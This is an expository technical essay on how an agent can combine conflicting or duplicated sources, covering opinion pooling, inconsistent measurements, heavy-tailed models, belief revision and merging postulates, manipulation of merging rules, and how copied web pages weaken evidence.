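The right rule depends on how the sources got their probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish sources that interpret the same information differently from sources that each have private information. If several experts read the same study and all arrive at 90%, the combined probability should be 90%, which both weighted pools give. If each expert arrives at 90% from separate evidence, it should be higher. With even prior odds, two such estimates combine to odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or about 99%, which the product rule gives.

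The product rule needs a correction when the prior is not even. Suppose a claim starts at 10%, and two sources with independent evidence each raise it to 30%. Multiplying their probabilities and rescaling gives 16%, lower than either source's figure, because the product counts the low prior twice. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula, which divides out the extra copies of the prior and yields 62% in this example.

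The linear pool suits cases where one source is right and the agent doesn't know which. This fairly describes many flat contradictions on the web. Koliander and colleagues point out that each source's weight then acts as the probability that its model is correct.

When an agent averages probabilities, the result can depend on whether it averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one source gives a claim 90% and another 10%, and then a report arrives with a likelihood ratio of 4 favouring the claim. If the agent averages first, it gets 50%, and the report raises this to 80%. If it updates each source's figure first, it gets 97% and 31%, which average 64%. The logarithmic pool gives 80% in either order. Dietrich and List warn that if the order matters, somebody could influence the result by choosing when to disclose information.

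Each rule also has its own weakness against planted pages. Suppose nine honest pages put a claim's probability at 90% and one planted page puts it at one in a trillion. The linear pool with equal weights gives 81%, the logarithmic pool 31%, and the product rule 0.04%. Web pages seldom state probabilities, so the agent usually assigns them itself and can set a minimum of, say, 1%, which raises the logarithmic pool's result to 82%.

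Setting a minimum on the probability each source can give doesn't stop many planted pages from outweighing an honest one. If one honest page gives the claim 90% and nine planted pages give it 10%, the linear pool gives 18%, the logarithmic pool 15%, and the product rule about one in 43 million. Under either pool, the planted pages cannot push the result below 10%, however many there are. But pooling limits honest pages in the same way. Nine independent confirmations at 90% still average 90%, although together they support a much higher probability.

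### Why the average of two measurements looks so precise

Suppose two sources measure the same quantity and report 10 and 30, each with a standard error (the typical size of its mistakes) of 1. The usual method assumes that errors are normally distributed and weights each reading by 1/(standard error)². It gives a combined estimate of 20 with a standard error of 0.71, so the true value should lie between about 18.6 and 21.4 with 95% probability, even though neither source supports any value in that range.

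The algebra shows where the disagreement goes. Under normal errors, the likelihood of a true value μ is proportional to

exp(−½[(10 − μ)² + (30 − μ)²])

and the part in square brackets equals

2(μ − 20)² + 200

The first term describes a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard error of 1/√2, or 0.71. The second term measures how far apart the readings are. It doesn't contain μ, so it shrinks the likelihood of every value of μ by the same factor, e⁻¹⁰⁰, which rescaling removes. Readings of 19 and 21 would leave 2 in place of 200 and give the same answer. Dempster's rule does something similar when it deletes K and divides by 1 − K. As *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) points out, the final uncertainty depends only on the stated errors, not on the spread of the data.

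This calculation also uses the product rule, and each source comes close to having a veto, because the tails of a normal curve fall so fast that a reading of 10 makes 30 almost impossible, and vice versa. The combined estimate is 20 because that value is the least improbable for both sources together, as the tumour was for the two doctors. If 20 were correct, both sources would be wrong by ten standard errors, and an error that large should occur less than once in 10²² readings.

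### Widening the error bars

A common remedy keeps the average and increases its uncertainty. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, multiplies the standard error by a scale factor:

S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of readings, and χ² is the sum of their squared distances from the average, each measured in standard errors. For 10 and 30, χ² is 10² + 10² = 200, so S is 14.1 and the result becomes 20 ± 10. In its 2012 review, as quoted by a blogger on Science 2.0, the group wrote that when the disagreement is very large, "we may choose not to use the average at all". The blogger complains that the group sometimes applies the scale factor anyway.

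A random-effects model reaches a similar result by assuming that each source has an unknown bias in addition to its stated error. It estimates the typical size of these biases from the spread of the readings. For readings of 10 and 30, the usual method again gives 20 ± 10.

*Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed measurements of lines about 13 nanometres wide on semiconductor samples, made with two kinds of electron microscopy and with X-ray scattering. The results from the three methods ranged from marginally consistent to slightly inconsistent. A random-effects model gave a 95% uncertainty of ±0.8 nanometres. A model that assumed no hidden biases understated this by up to a factor of five. An industry roadmap sets a target of ±0.17 nanometres and recommends combining methods to reach it, so a manufacturer could appear to meet the target just by ignoring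 the disagreement between methods.

Widening the stated uncertainties treats every source alike, which can unfairly discount the careful ones. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019), a study of conflicting measurements of the strength of gravity, criticizes the usual random-effects model for adding the same extra uncertainty to every result, however far it is from the consensus. The paper's alternative can add different amounts to different groups of results.

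Widening also assumes that all the sources measured the same thing. *Dark Energy Constraints and Joint Cosmological Inference from Mutually Inconsistent Observations* (2025) applies a version of it to three sets of observations that seem to disagree under the standard model of cosmology. The method yields a standard model with error bars wide enough to fit all three, but the paper acknowledges that this happens by construction. The method could not have revealed whether the standard model was wrong. Dixson and colleagues describe a more mundane case, in which a line with sloping sides is wider at one end of the slope than the other, so two methods can report different widths and both be right. An agent should check that its sources measured the same quantity before it averages them.

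### Heavy tails

Another approach is to assume that a source may occasionally be badly wrong and to model its errors with a Student-t distribution. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the probability density of an error z is proportional to (1 + z²/3)⁻².

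If both sources have such errors, the likelihood of 20 is proportional to (1 + 100/3)⁻⁴, because both readings are off by 10. The likelihood of 10 is proportional to (1 + 400/3)⁻², because one reading is exact and the other is off by 20. This is about 77 times the likelihood of 20. One large error is now more plausible than two medium ones, so the result has a peak near each reading and a deep valley between them.

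Separate peaks appear only when the conflict is strong. With these errors, two readings less than 2√3 (about 3.5) scale units apart produce a single peak at their midpoint, so heavy tails still give a compromise when sources differ slightly.

When two sources conflict, heavy-tailed models typically favour one and reject the other, wholly or partly, as the gap between them grows. Models that use normal distributions compromise between the sources instead. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, review five decades of results and object that this compromise can conflict with every source. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces the idea of using heavy-tailed models to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and the formal theory to work in the 1970s by Philip Dawid, Bruce Hill and Anthony O'Hagan.

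When two sources conflict sharply, the one whose errors have heavier tails has less influence on the combined estimate. If the first source has normal errors and the second has Student-t errors, readings of 10 and 30 give a combined estimate of about 10.2 ± 1. The second reading has little influence, and would have even less if it were further from the first. Swapping the error assumptions gives 29.8. Choosing the tails therefore decides in advance which source to believe in a serious conflict. Gagnon makes this choice openly, giving heavy tails to the prior information because the data can be trusted.

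When the two sources' error distributions have equally heavy tails, the combined distribution keeps a peak near each reading. If the second source's errors also have twice the scale, the peak near the first reading holds roughly eight times as much probability as the other, and this ratio stays close to eight however far apart the readings are. The agent therefore needs a third source to resolve the conflict, even when the readings are very far apart.

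If the third source also reports 10, assuming normal errors gives a combined estimate of 16.7 ± 0.58, which again matches none of the reports. With Student-t errors for all three, 10 is about 18,000 times as likely as 30. But if the second report of 10 is a copy of the first, the agent should still be undecided between 10 and 30.

Heavy-tailed distributions such as the Student-t give good protection against a single false report. If nine honest sources report 10 and a planted one reports 1,000, a normal model's estimate is the average, 109, while the Student-t estimate stays close to 10. But heavy tails give no protection when matching false reports outnumber the honest ones. With one honest reading of 10 and two planted readings of 30, the normal estimate is 23.3, while the Student-t model gives odds of 18,000 to 1 for 30 over 10.

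*Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (Desgagné, 2015) makes this limit precise for the harder case in which the size of the errors is also unknown. Complete rejection of outliers in this case requires tails even heavier than Student-t. The sound readings must also outnumber the high outliers and the low outliers, counted separately. Five sound readings can therefore prevail over eight bad ones if four are far too high and four far too low, but not if all eight are on the same side, as identical planted figures would be.

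Complete rejection applies to extreme conflicts, but many real conflicts are moderate. *Reconciliating Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) argues that a good method should reduce a reading's influence gradually, because in moderate conflicts nobody can be sure whether the reading is an outlier. The 2004 *Review of Particle Properties* observes that it "is not infrequent" for the main body of data to be wrong instead of the outlier.

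### Which number to report

For readings of 10 and 30, the methods give an agent very different things to report:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal errors | 20 ± 0.71 |
| Scale factor or random effects | 20 ± 10 |
| Linear pool of the two bell curves | 10 ± 1 or 30 ± 1, equally likely |
| Student-t errors for both | equal peaks near 10.2 and 29.8 |
| Normal errors for the first, Student-t for the second | 10.2 ± 1 |

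An agent should not report 20 ± 0.71 unless it has good reason to think both sources made huge errors in opposite directions. The range 20 ± 10 better reflects the uncertainty, but it suggests that 20 is the most likely value.

If the agent may give only one number, the best choice depends on how much harm errors of different sizes would do. Under the linear pool, 20 has an expected squared error of 101, compared with 201 for either reading, so it is a sensible figure for someone setting a budget who mainly needs to avoid a very large error. But 20 has practically no chance of being within 2 of the truth, while 10 and 30 each have about a 48% chance. A user who asks how many people died in an accident wants the true number, so it is better for the agent to give both figures and their sources.

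## Belief revision and belief merging in logic

Most documents make plain statements, without probabilities or error bars. Logicians have two theories about how to combine such statements when they contradict each other. Belief revision deals with an agent that already holds some beliefs and then receives a new statement. Belief merging deals with an agent that combines statements from several sources of equal standing all at once. In the standard version of revision, receiving the same statement a second time has no further effect on the agent's beliefs, whereas in the standard version of merging, a single duplicate can determine the result.

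### Revising beliefs one statement at a time

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the classic theory of revision in 1985, and logicians call it AGM after their initials. The theory doesn't tell an agent exactly which beliefs to give up. It lists postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable method of revision should meet. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014), in *Compositional Belief Update*, set out a widely used version with six postulates. If B is what the agent believes, A is the new statement and B ∗ A is what the agent believes afterwards, they amount to this:

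- B ∗ A implies A.
- If A is consistent with B, then B ∗ A is simply B and A together.
- If A doesn't contradict itself, then B ∗ A is consistent.
- Wording makes no difference, so logically equivalent beliefs and statements give equivalent results.
- Revising by "A and C" gives the same result as revising by A and then adding C, as long as C is consistent with B ∗ A (this covers the last two postulates).

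The first postulate, success, requires the agent to accept all new information. Suppose an agent believes that a factory opened in 1931 and employed 400 people, and then reads a page that gives the opening year as 1932. The agent must believe 1932 and give up 1931. The postulates leave open whether it also gives up the figure of 400.

It follows that repeating a statement does not change the agent's beliefs. After the agent has revised by A, the success postulate guarantees that its beliefs imply A. If it receives A again, A is consistent with those beliefs, so under the second postulate the agent only adds A, which it already believes. A hundred pages that give 1931 therefore leave the agent with the same beliefs as one page.

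The order of the statements matters a great deal. If a hundred pages give the year as 1931 and the next gives 1932, the success postulate requires the agent to believe 1932. An attacker therefore needs only one page, as long as the agent reads it last, and gains nothing by publishing more copies.

Always accepting the latest report makes more sense when the world has changed. Delgrande and colleagues describe a separate operation, called update, for this case. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two buildings, a factory and a depot, is open. If it learns that the factory is open, revision leads it to conclude that the depot is closed. If it learns that the factory has just opened, update leaves it unsure about the depot, which may have been open all along. Update suits a newer count of the countries that recognise same-sex marriage, but not a newer report of the year a factory opened,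 since that year doesn't change.

### Several revisions in a row

The AGM postulates say little about how one revision should affect the next. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for this in 1997. In their approach, the agent revises its whole state of mind, which includes a ranking of the alternatives it doesn't believe. Under one of their postulates, if a second statement contradicts the first, the agent must end up with the same beliefs as if it had never received the first.

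If an agent applies the success postulate to each page in turn, a single page for 1932 overrides a hundred earlier pages for 1931. The ranking could record the repetition, for instance by moving 1932 down one place each time a page supports 1931, but the postulate would still move 1932 to the top as soon as any page supported it.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, report an objection from James Delgrande, Didier Dubois and Jérôme Lang that if all the statements describe a world that isn't changing, there is no reason to prefer the last one. Konieczny and Pino Pérez add that several papers on iterated revision don't seem to distinguish more recent information from more reliable information.

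Delgrande, Dubois and Lang propose giving each statement an explicit reliability weight and combining all the statements by weight, regardless of the order in which they arrived. A statement then prevails over any number of contrary statements with lower weights. This would stop many obscure pages from overturning an official record, if the agent assigns the weights correctly. The weights must also mean the same thing for every source. Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider that assumption sensible for identical sensors but unrealistic for many other sources, such as agents that reason for themselves.

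Another option is to drop the success postulate and let the agent refuse some statements, which logicians call non-prioritized revision. A simple version protects a core of beliefs by rejecting anything that contradicts it, so the latest source can't overturn them. But if a false claim gets into the core, the agent will reject the correction too. The risk is greater if repetition makes a belief harder to dislodge, because an attacker could then repeat a false claim early on and cause the agent to reject the truth later.

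Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that non-prioritized revision still combines the old beliefs with only one new statement at a time. It doesn't extend easily to many sources of equal standing, which is the case belief merging addresses.

### The postulates for merging

In belief merging, each source supplies a set of statements called a base. The agent collects the bases in a profile, which may contain the same base more than once. The agent may also have a constraint, a statement that the result must satisfy, such as "the factory opened in exactly one year". A merging operator takes the profile and the constraint and returns a set of possible worlds, each a complete description that makes every statement in question true or false. The agent believes whatever is true in all of these worlds.

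Konieczny and Pino Pérez list nine postulates for such operators:

- **IC0:** The result satisfies the constraint.
- **IC1:** If the constraint is consistent, so is the result.
- **IC2:** If all the bases and the constraint are consistent with one another, the result is simply all of them together.
- **IC3:** Wording makes no difference.
- **IC4:** When an agent merges two bases that each satisfy the constraint, the result is compatible with both or with neither. This is the fairness postulate.
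- **IC5:** If the separate results for two groups of sources have some worlds in common, the result for the combined group includes those worlds.
- **IC6:** In that case, the result for the combined group includes no other worlds.
- **IC7 and IC8:** If the constraint becomes stricter but still allows some of the chosen worlds, the new result is exactly those worlds.

An operator satisfies all nine postulates only if, for each profile, it ranks the possible worlds by plausibility and returns the most plausible ones that the constraint allows.

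Two further postulates describe different ways to handle disagreement. The majority postulate requires that a group of sources' view prevails if the group appears enough times, without fixing how many. The arbitration postulate favours compromise. Suppose one source considers "warm" more plausible than "cold", another considers "warm" more plausible than "hot", and "cold" and "hot" are equally plausible for the two sources together. An arbitration operator must then choose "warm".

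### Four co-owners and a swimming pool

Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the two attitudes with the co-owners of a block of flats, who are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a private car park. The constraint is that building two or more of these will raise the rent. The first two co-owners want all three and don't care about the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without a rent increase, and has no view on the pool.

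The distance between an outcome and a co-owner is the number of yes-or-no items that would have to change to satisfy that person. If the group builds everything and the rent goes up, the distance is 0 for each of the first two co-owners, 4 for the third and 1 for the fourth. One majority operator adds up the distances and picks the outcome with the smallest sum. Gmax, an arbitration operator, picks the outcome whose largest distance is smallest, and breaks ties by comparing the next largest distance, and so on. The table shows the main outcomes that the constraint allows.

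| Outcome | Distances for the four co-owners | Sum | Sorted for Gmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything, rent rises | 0, 0, 4, 1 | 5 | 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Tennis court and car park, rent rises | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 6 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Tennis court only | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Car park only | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Pool only | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 7 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Build nothing | 3, 3, 0, 2 | 8 | 3, 3, 2, 0 |

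The sum selects building everything and raising the rent. Gmax selects the tennis court only or the car park only, with no rent increase.

The first two co-owners want the same thing, so it matters whether they are really two people. If the second is the first under another name, removing the duplicate lowers the sum for building only the tennis court or only the car park to 4, while the sum for building everything stays at 5. The sum operator then agrees with Gmax, so a single fake identity was enough to get all three projects built. Gmax gives the same answer however many copies of the first co-owner vote, because building everything remains at distance 4 from the third co-owner.

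Gmax gets this resistance by giving great weight to whoever is furthest from an outcome, which also gives influence to a single extreme source. It can also return a result that nobody proposed, such as building only a tennis court, which none of the four co-owners asked for. Such a result may be a good compromise between people's wishes, but it is a poor way to settle a fact, just as 20 is a doubtful answer when one instrument reads 10 and another reads 30.

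Distances also don't show which statements are in dispute. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe two possible worlds, each at distance 1 from all four sources. In the first, all the sources are wrong about the same statement, while in the second, each is wrong about a different one. The sum and Gmax rate these worlds equally, but conflict-based operators can distinguish them because they record the disputed statements instead of counting them. If the sources are independent, the second world is usually more plausible, since separate sources tend to make different mistakes. If all four copied the same page, a single error on that page would be enough to produce the first world.

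### Why one duplicate breaks a tie

The merging postulates make some sensitivity to copies unavoidable. Suppose source K₁ allows exactly one possible world, in which the factory opened in 1931, and source K₂ allows exactly one, in which it opened in 1932. The constraint is that K₁ or K₂ is right.

1. When the agent merges K₁ and K₂, IC0 means that the result can contain only these two worlds.
2. IC1 means that it contains at least one of them.
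3. IC4 means that if it contains one, it also contains the other. The result is therefore "1931 or 1932".
4. When the agent merges K₂ alone, IC2 makes the result 1932.
5. The results of steps 3 and 4 have one world in common, which is 1932. IC5 and IC6 therefore make 1932 the only result when the agent merges K₁, K₂ and another K₂.

If repetition made no difference, listing K₂ twice in the profile would have to give "1931 or 1932" again. So no operator can satisfy all the postulates if repetition never changes its result. Konieczny and Pino Pérez had published an impossibility result of this kind years earlier, in *On the logic of merging* (1998).

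The proof applies to both majority operators and arbitration operators such as Gmax. But it shows only that a copy breaks a tie, not that enough copies always win. In the co-owners example, building everything and building only the tennis court weren't tied, so copies of the first co-owner didn't change Gmax's result.

IC6 is the easiest of these postulates to question. The second K₂ should change the result only if it is independent of the first. But a profile contains only the bases, with no record of where each source got its information, so a merging operator has to return the same answer whether the second K₂ is an independent report or a copy of the first.

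*A principled analysis of merging operations in possibilistic logic* (Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, 2013) attaches a degree of certainty to each statement and distinguishes two kinds of merging operator. Idempotent operators give no extra weight to direct repetition, so they suit sources that aren't independent. Reinforcement operators raise the certainty of a claim when sources agree on it, which is appropriate when the sources are independent. If two pages each support a claim with certainty 0.6, an idempotent operator that keeps the larger value leaves it at 0.6, while a reinforcement operator based on multiplication raises it to 0.84, as Dempster's rule does.

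Even an idempotent operator can make a claim more certain than either of two sources that support it. In one of Benferhat and colleagues' examples, two sources each support a claim with certainty 0.2, but averaging them gives it a certainty of 0.5. The increase comes from other statements, which the sources make with more certainty. One source says that ψ is true, and the other says that ψ implies the claim. This is useful when two honest pages each hold part of the evidence, but a flooder could also use it by spreading a false argument over several pages that don't repeat each other.

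### Sources that lie

A source may also misreport its beliefs to influence the result. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2011) studies which operators give a source an incentive to do this, assuming it knows how the operator works and what all the others will report. An operator is strategy-proof if no source can ever get a result it likes better by lying.

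Whether a source benefits from lying depends on what it wants, and the study used three main measures of satisfaction. Under the weakest, a source is satisfied if the result is compatible with its real belief base, and under the strictest, only if the result implies that base. The third measure is the share of worlds in the result that the source's real base allows.

Suppose three friends are planning a holiday. Marie would accept staying at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long holiday that includes both the mountains and the seaside. Alain would accept a short trip to the mountains or a long stay at the seaside. Pierre would accept staying at home or a long stay at the seaside. If plans are ranked by the sum of their distances from what each friend would accept, staying at home, the short mountain trip and the long seaside stay tie for first place with a total distance of 1, even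 though Marie doesn't want the long seaside stay.

Marie can rule out the long seaside stay by hiding one of her own wishes. If she leaves out the long holiday with both sea and mountains, the long seaside stay is further from anything she says she wants, and its total distance rises from 1 to 2. The result is then staying at home or a short trip to the mountains, both of which Marie likes.

In general, summed distances of this kind are strategy-proof under all three measures if the source that might lie allows only one possible world. They are also strategy-proof under the two all-or-nothing measures if there are just two sources and no constraint. Gmax is much easier to manipulate. Under the weakest measure and the share measure, a source can sometimes gain by lying even when there are only two sources, there is no constraint and the liar allows only one world.

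A source can manipulate an arbitration operator such as Gmax by exaggerating. Suppose one source denies four separate statements, while a second accepts the first two and denies the others. Gmax selects the worlds halfway between them, so it accepts exactly one of the first two statements, which contradicts the second source. If the second source pretends to accept all four, Gmax returns every world in which exactly two of the four are true, including the one the second source really believes in. Everaere and colleagues explain that arbitration operators keep the result close to every source, so a small change in one base can change the whole result. With majority operators, bases that are far from the majority often have no effect anyway.

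The "drastic" distance is the crudest in the study and also the most robust. It is 0 if a source allows a world and 1 if it doesn't. With this distance, no source can gain by lying under any of the three measures, whatever formula combines the distances. Adding up drastic distances is close to approval voting, in which each voter may support any number of candidates and the one with the most support wins.

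This protection doesn't extend to flooding, because Everaere and colleagues studied sources that lie about their beliefs, not sources that submit several bases. Under approval voting, a source can still gain by voting twice even if it can't gain by lying. If one genuine page gives 1931 and two planted pages give 1932, merging by summed drastic distances selects 1932. Gmax doesn't prevent this, since it gives the same results as the sum when the distances are drastic.

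### Merging when reliability is unknown

The standard postulates treat sources as equally reliable. Liberatore (2021), in *Merging with unknown reliability*, argues that this is a mistake when an agent doesn't know how reliable its sources are. Suppose two sources rate how unlikely three scenarios are, with 0 being the most likely. Scenario A gets 3 from the first source and 0 from the second, B gets 1 from both, and C gets 0 and 3. With equal weights, B has the lowest total, so merging selects only B.

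The agent then learns that the first source is twice as reliable as the second. Doubling the first source's ratings gives totals of 6 for A, 3 for B and 3 for C, so the answer changes from B to "B or C". Learning more about its sources has left the agent less sure of the answer. Liberatore concludes that the agent wasn't entitled to settle on B in the first place.

Liberatore instead considers every possible set of positive weights. The agent keeps each world that is best under at least one set, and believes only what is true in all the worlds it keeps. In the example, it starts by believing "A, B or C", and learning about the first source narrows this to "B or C". A compromise can still be excluded. If B had a rating of 2 from both sources, no weights would make it best, because beating A would require the first source to have at least twice the weight of the second, while beating C would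 require the second to have at least twice the weight of the first.

Duplicating a statement doesn't change this method's result. If a statement appears twice, the weights of the two copies add up, and the method already covers the case of a single copy with that combined weight. Majorities have no effect either. If one page gives 1931 and a hundred give 1932, the result is "1931 or 1932", because the single page could be more reliable than all the others together. Liberatore defends this by pointing to widely held false beliefs, such as the idea that Napoleon was short.

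With drastic distances, the method gives the same result as an older one based on maximal consistent subsets. The agent finds every group of statements that is consistent with the constraint and can't be enlarged without creating a contradiction. It then accepts whatever follows from every one of these groups. Suppose one page says that the factory opened in 1931 and was in Leeds, while another says that it opened in 1932 and employed 400 people. One group contains 1931 and the other contains 1932, but both contain Leeds and 400 employees. The agent can therefore accept the location and the number of employees, and leave the year open.

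This works only if the agent splits the pages into separate statements. If it treats each page as a single claim, it must accept or reject the whole page, so it can conclude neither the location nor the number of employees. Some critics considered maximal consistent subsets unsuitable for merging because this method ignores how many sources support a statement. Liberatore replies that an agent should ignore that number when it knows nothing about the sources' reliability. Everaere and colleagues found that no source can gain by lying under this method if gain is judged by either of the all-or-nothing measures.

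The method ignores copies, so it must break at least one of the standard postulates. Liberatore shows that with ordinary distances it breaks IC8, but wrongly lists IC6 among the postulates it satisfies. Merging "1931" with "1932" leaves both years open, and "1932" alone gives 1932, so IC6 would require one "1931" and two "1932"s to give 1932. But Liberatore's own argument against majorities shows that both years stay open in that case. The proof of IC6 overlooks weights that make 1931 the only answer for the first group ("1931" and "1932"), which contradicts the second group's answer of 1932.

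The main drawback is that evidence never accumulates, as with any method that gives each distinct answer the same weight. An attacker can't make the agent believe 1940, but can make it answer "1931, 1932 or 1940" by planting one page, which is enough if the attacker only wants to keep the agent from reaching a conclusion.

### Disjunctive and quota merging

Liberatore also considers a case where one source is completely right but the agent doesn't know which. For example, a patient's breathing problems might come from the heart, the lungs or an allergy. If the heart is the cause, the cardiologist is probably right about everything, and the other specialists can only add detail. The agent therefore treats each specialist in turn as fully reliable, adds what it can from the others, and keeps all the resulting possibilities.

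In disjunctive merging, every world in the result must agree with at least one source, provided that some source is compatible with the constraint. The result therefore can't be a compromise that no source proposed. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the example of doctors who recommend different treatments for the same patient, where it seems better to choose one treatment than to blend them. The restriction also guarantees that if every source implies a statement, the result implies it too.

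Copies can still change the result of disjunctive merging. The operator Gmin, which sorts distances from smallest to largest, is disjunctive, but it also satisfies all nine merging postulates, so one duplicate still breaks a tie.

Quota merging is a disjunctive method that keeps every world that agrees with at least a fixed number of sources. Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider it a good compromise between logical properties, ease of computation, resistance to lying and how much an agent can conclude. With a quota of 1, the method keeps any answer that a source supports, and extra copies of a source have no effect. An answer needs support from at least three sources if the quota is 3.

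If the quota is fixed, someone who plants pages can push a false answer over it but can't remove a true answer that already meets it. If three genuine pages give 1931 and a thousand planted ones give 1932, a quota of 3 produces "1931 or 1932". This protection disappears if the quota rises with the number of pages, as it would if an answer needed support from half of them.

Any quota above 1 excludes a correct source that stands alone, and an attacker can meet the quota by publishing a few more pages. Raising the quota therefore helps only if the agent counts sources instead of documents, so it must first work out which documents share an origin.

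## Copied sources and shared origins

A quota, like most of the other methods, works only if the agent counts sources instead of documents. The count matters a lot in the example of the careful source, where that source gives A with a likelihood ratio of 19 and some ordinary pages give B, each with a ratio of 1.5 when taken alone.

If each ordinary page is based on separate research, their ratios multiply. Seven pages give 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, just short of the careful source's 19 to 1. An eighth raises this to about 26 to 1 and makes B more likely. If the other seven are unchecked copies of the first, all eight together give a ratio of only 1.5, and eight thousand copies would give the same. If one person wrote all eight and would have written them whatever the truth was, their ratio is 1. The probability of A in these three cases is 43%, 93% and 95%, respectively.

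### What a follower adds

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let X be the guru's endorsement of a claim H, and Y a follower's. The likelihood ratio of the two together is

P(X | H) / P(X | ¬H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, ¬H)

The first fraction is the guru's own likelihood ratio, and the second is what the follower adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru with probability 1 whether H is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 and the follower adds nothing, even if he is as reliable as the guru. The same goes for a follower who repeats only 40% of the guru's claims, as long as he is equally likely to repeat true and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

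Followers add evidence if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may reach the claim by a separate route, such as another experiment, or may start from the leader's reasons and test them critically. An example of the second is the student in Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019), who copies a classmate's exam answer but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake in it. If a web page checked an ordinary page's answer this way and never changed a correct one, its agreement would have a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, compared with 1.5 for a page whose author worked alone. If it caught only one mistake in ten, the ratio would be 1.11, and it would take 25 such pages, each checking separately, plus the original, to outweigh the careful source.

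In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alexandra (2014) sets out the argument in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of the same name. Followers who can't judge a claim may still be good at judging whom to believe, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, their agreement would be evidence, because climate scientists can tell which colleagues are competent. Alexandra finds this persuasive.

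Goldman's formula can accommodate Coady's point if the agent is unsure how good the leader is. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be a good source, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right half the time. The leader's report alone has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. If each follower separately repeats 80% of what a good source publishes and 20% of what a poor one does, one follower raises the ratio to 4.6, two raise it to 7.1 and three to 8.4. But followers provide evidence only about the leader, so no number of them can raise the ratio above 9, the ratio of a source known to be good, or outweigh the careful source's 19.

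Jennifer Lackey defended a similar view in 2013. As Barnett reports it, a follower's opinion counts if the follower thinks critically about the leader's reliability before relying on it. Barnett replies that the vetting is what provides evidence. Once the agent knows that the follower has vetted the leader and decided to trust it, the follower's agreement is predictable and adds nothing. For example, a newspaper's decision to subscribe to a news agency is some evidence that the agency is reliable. An agent should count that decision once, not again for every story the newspaper reprints.

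Coady also argues that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend to pass on only what they find plausible. Alexandra objects that people find a story plausible when it fits their existing beliefs, including false ones, and gives the example of the blood libel among antisemites in medieval Europe. Research does find that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so as they circulate. But colleagues have a stake in the truth, some of them can check the story, and they know who is unreliable, which is often not the case on the web. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

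An agent needs a default for pages whose origins it doesn't know. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may presume experts are independent, and so count them, unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman thinks a layperson can't take independence for granted. His view is safer for web pages, since Tencent's assistant cited several URLs with the same origin in a third of the audited runs.

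### Agreement without copying

Sources can also be dependent without copying one another. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. They all say that a certain chicken is male. Dawn judges by its head movements, which are also 90% reliable, and says it is female. The two answers are equally likely, because people who apply the same method correctly will always agree, so their number adds no evidence. Similarly, fifty websites that each got a factory's opening year from the same language model would provide little more evidence than one.

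Dependence of this kind limits where the Condorcet jury theorem (1785) applies. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers and that each is independently right with the same probability above one half. The majority's chance of being right then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

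Now suppose that on one question in five, all the voters copy a single page, which is also right 60% of the time. The correlation between any two voters is then 0.2, where 0 means that whether one is right doesn't help predict whether the other is, and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. On the copied questions, the majority is right only 60% of the time, like the page. Even if it is always right on the other questions, its overall accuracy can't exceed 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%, however many people vote.

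This ceiling depends on more than the correlation. Suppose instead that nobody copies, but one question in five is misleading, perhaps because an old record contains an error. Each voter is right 71% of the time on ordinary questions and 16% of the time on misleading ones. The average accuracy is still 60% and the correlation is still about 0.2, but the majority's accuracy now approaches only 80%, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

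For averages of measurements, there is an exact formula for what correlation costs. If n readings have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average is as precise as the average of this many independent readings:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

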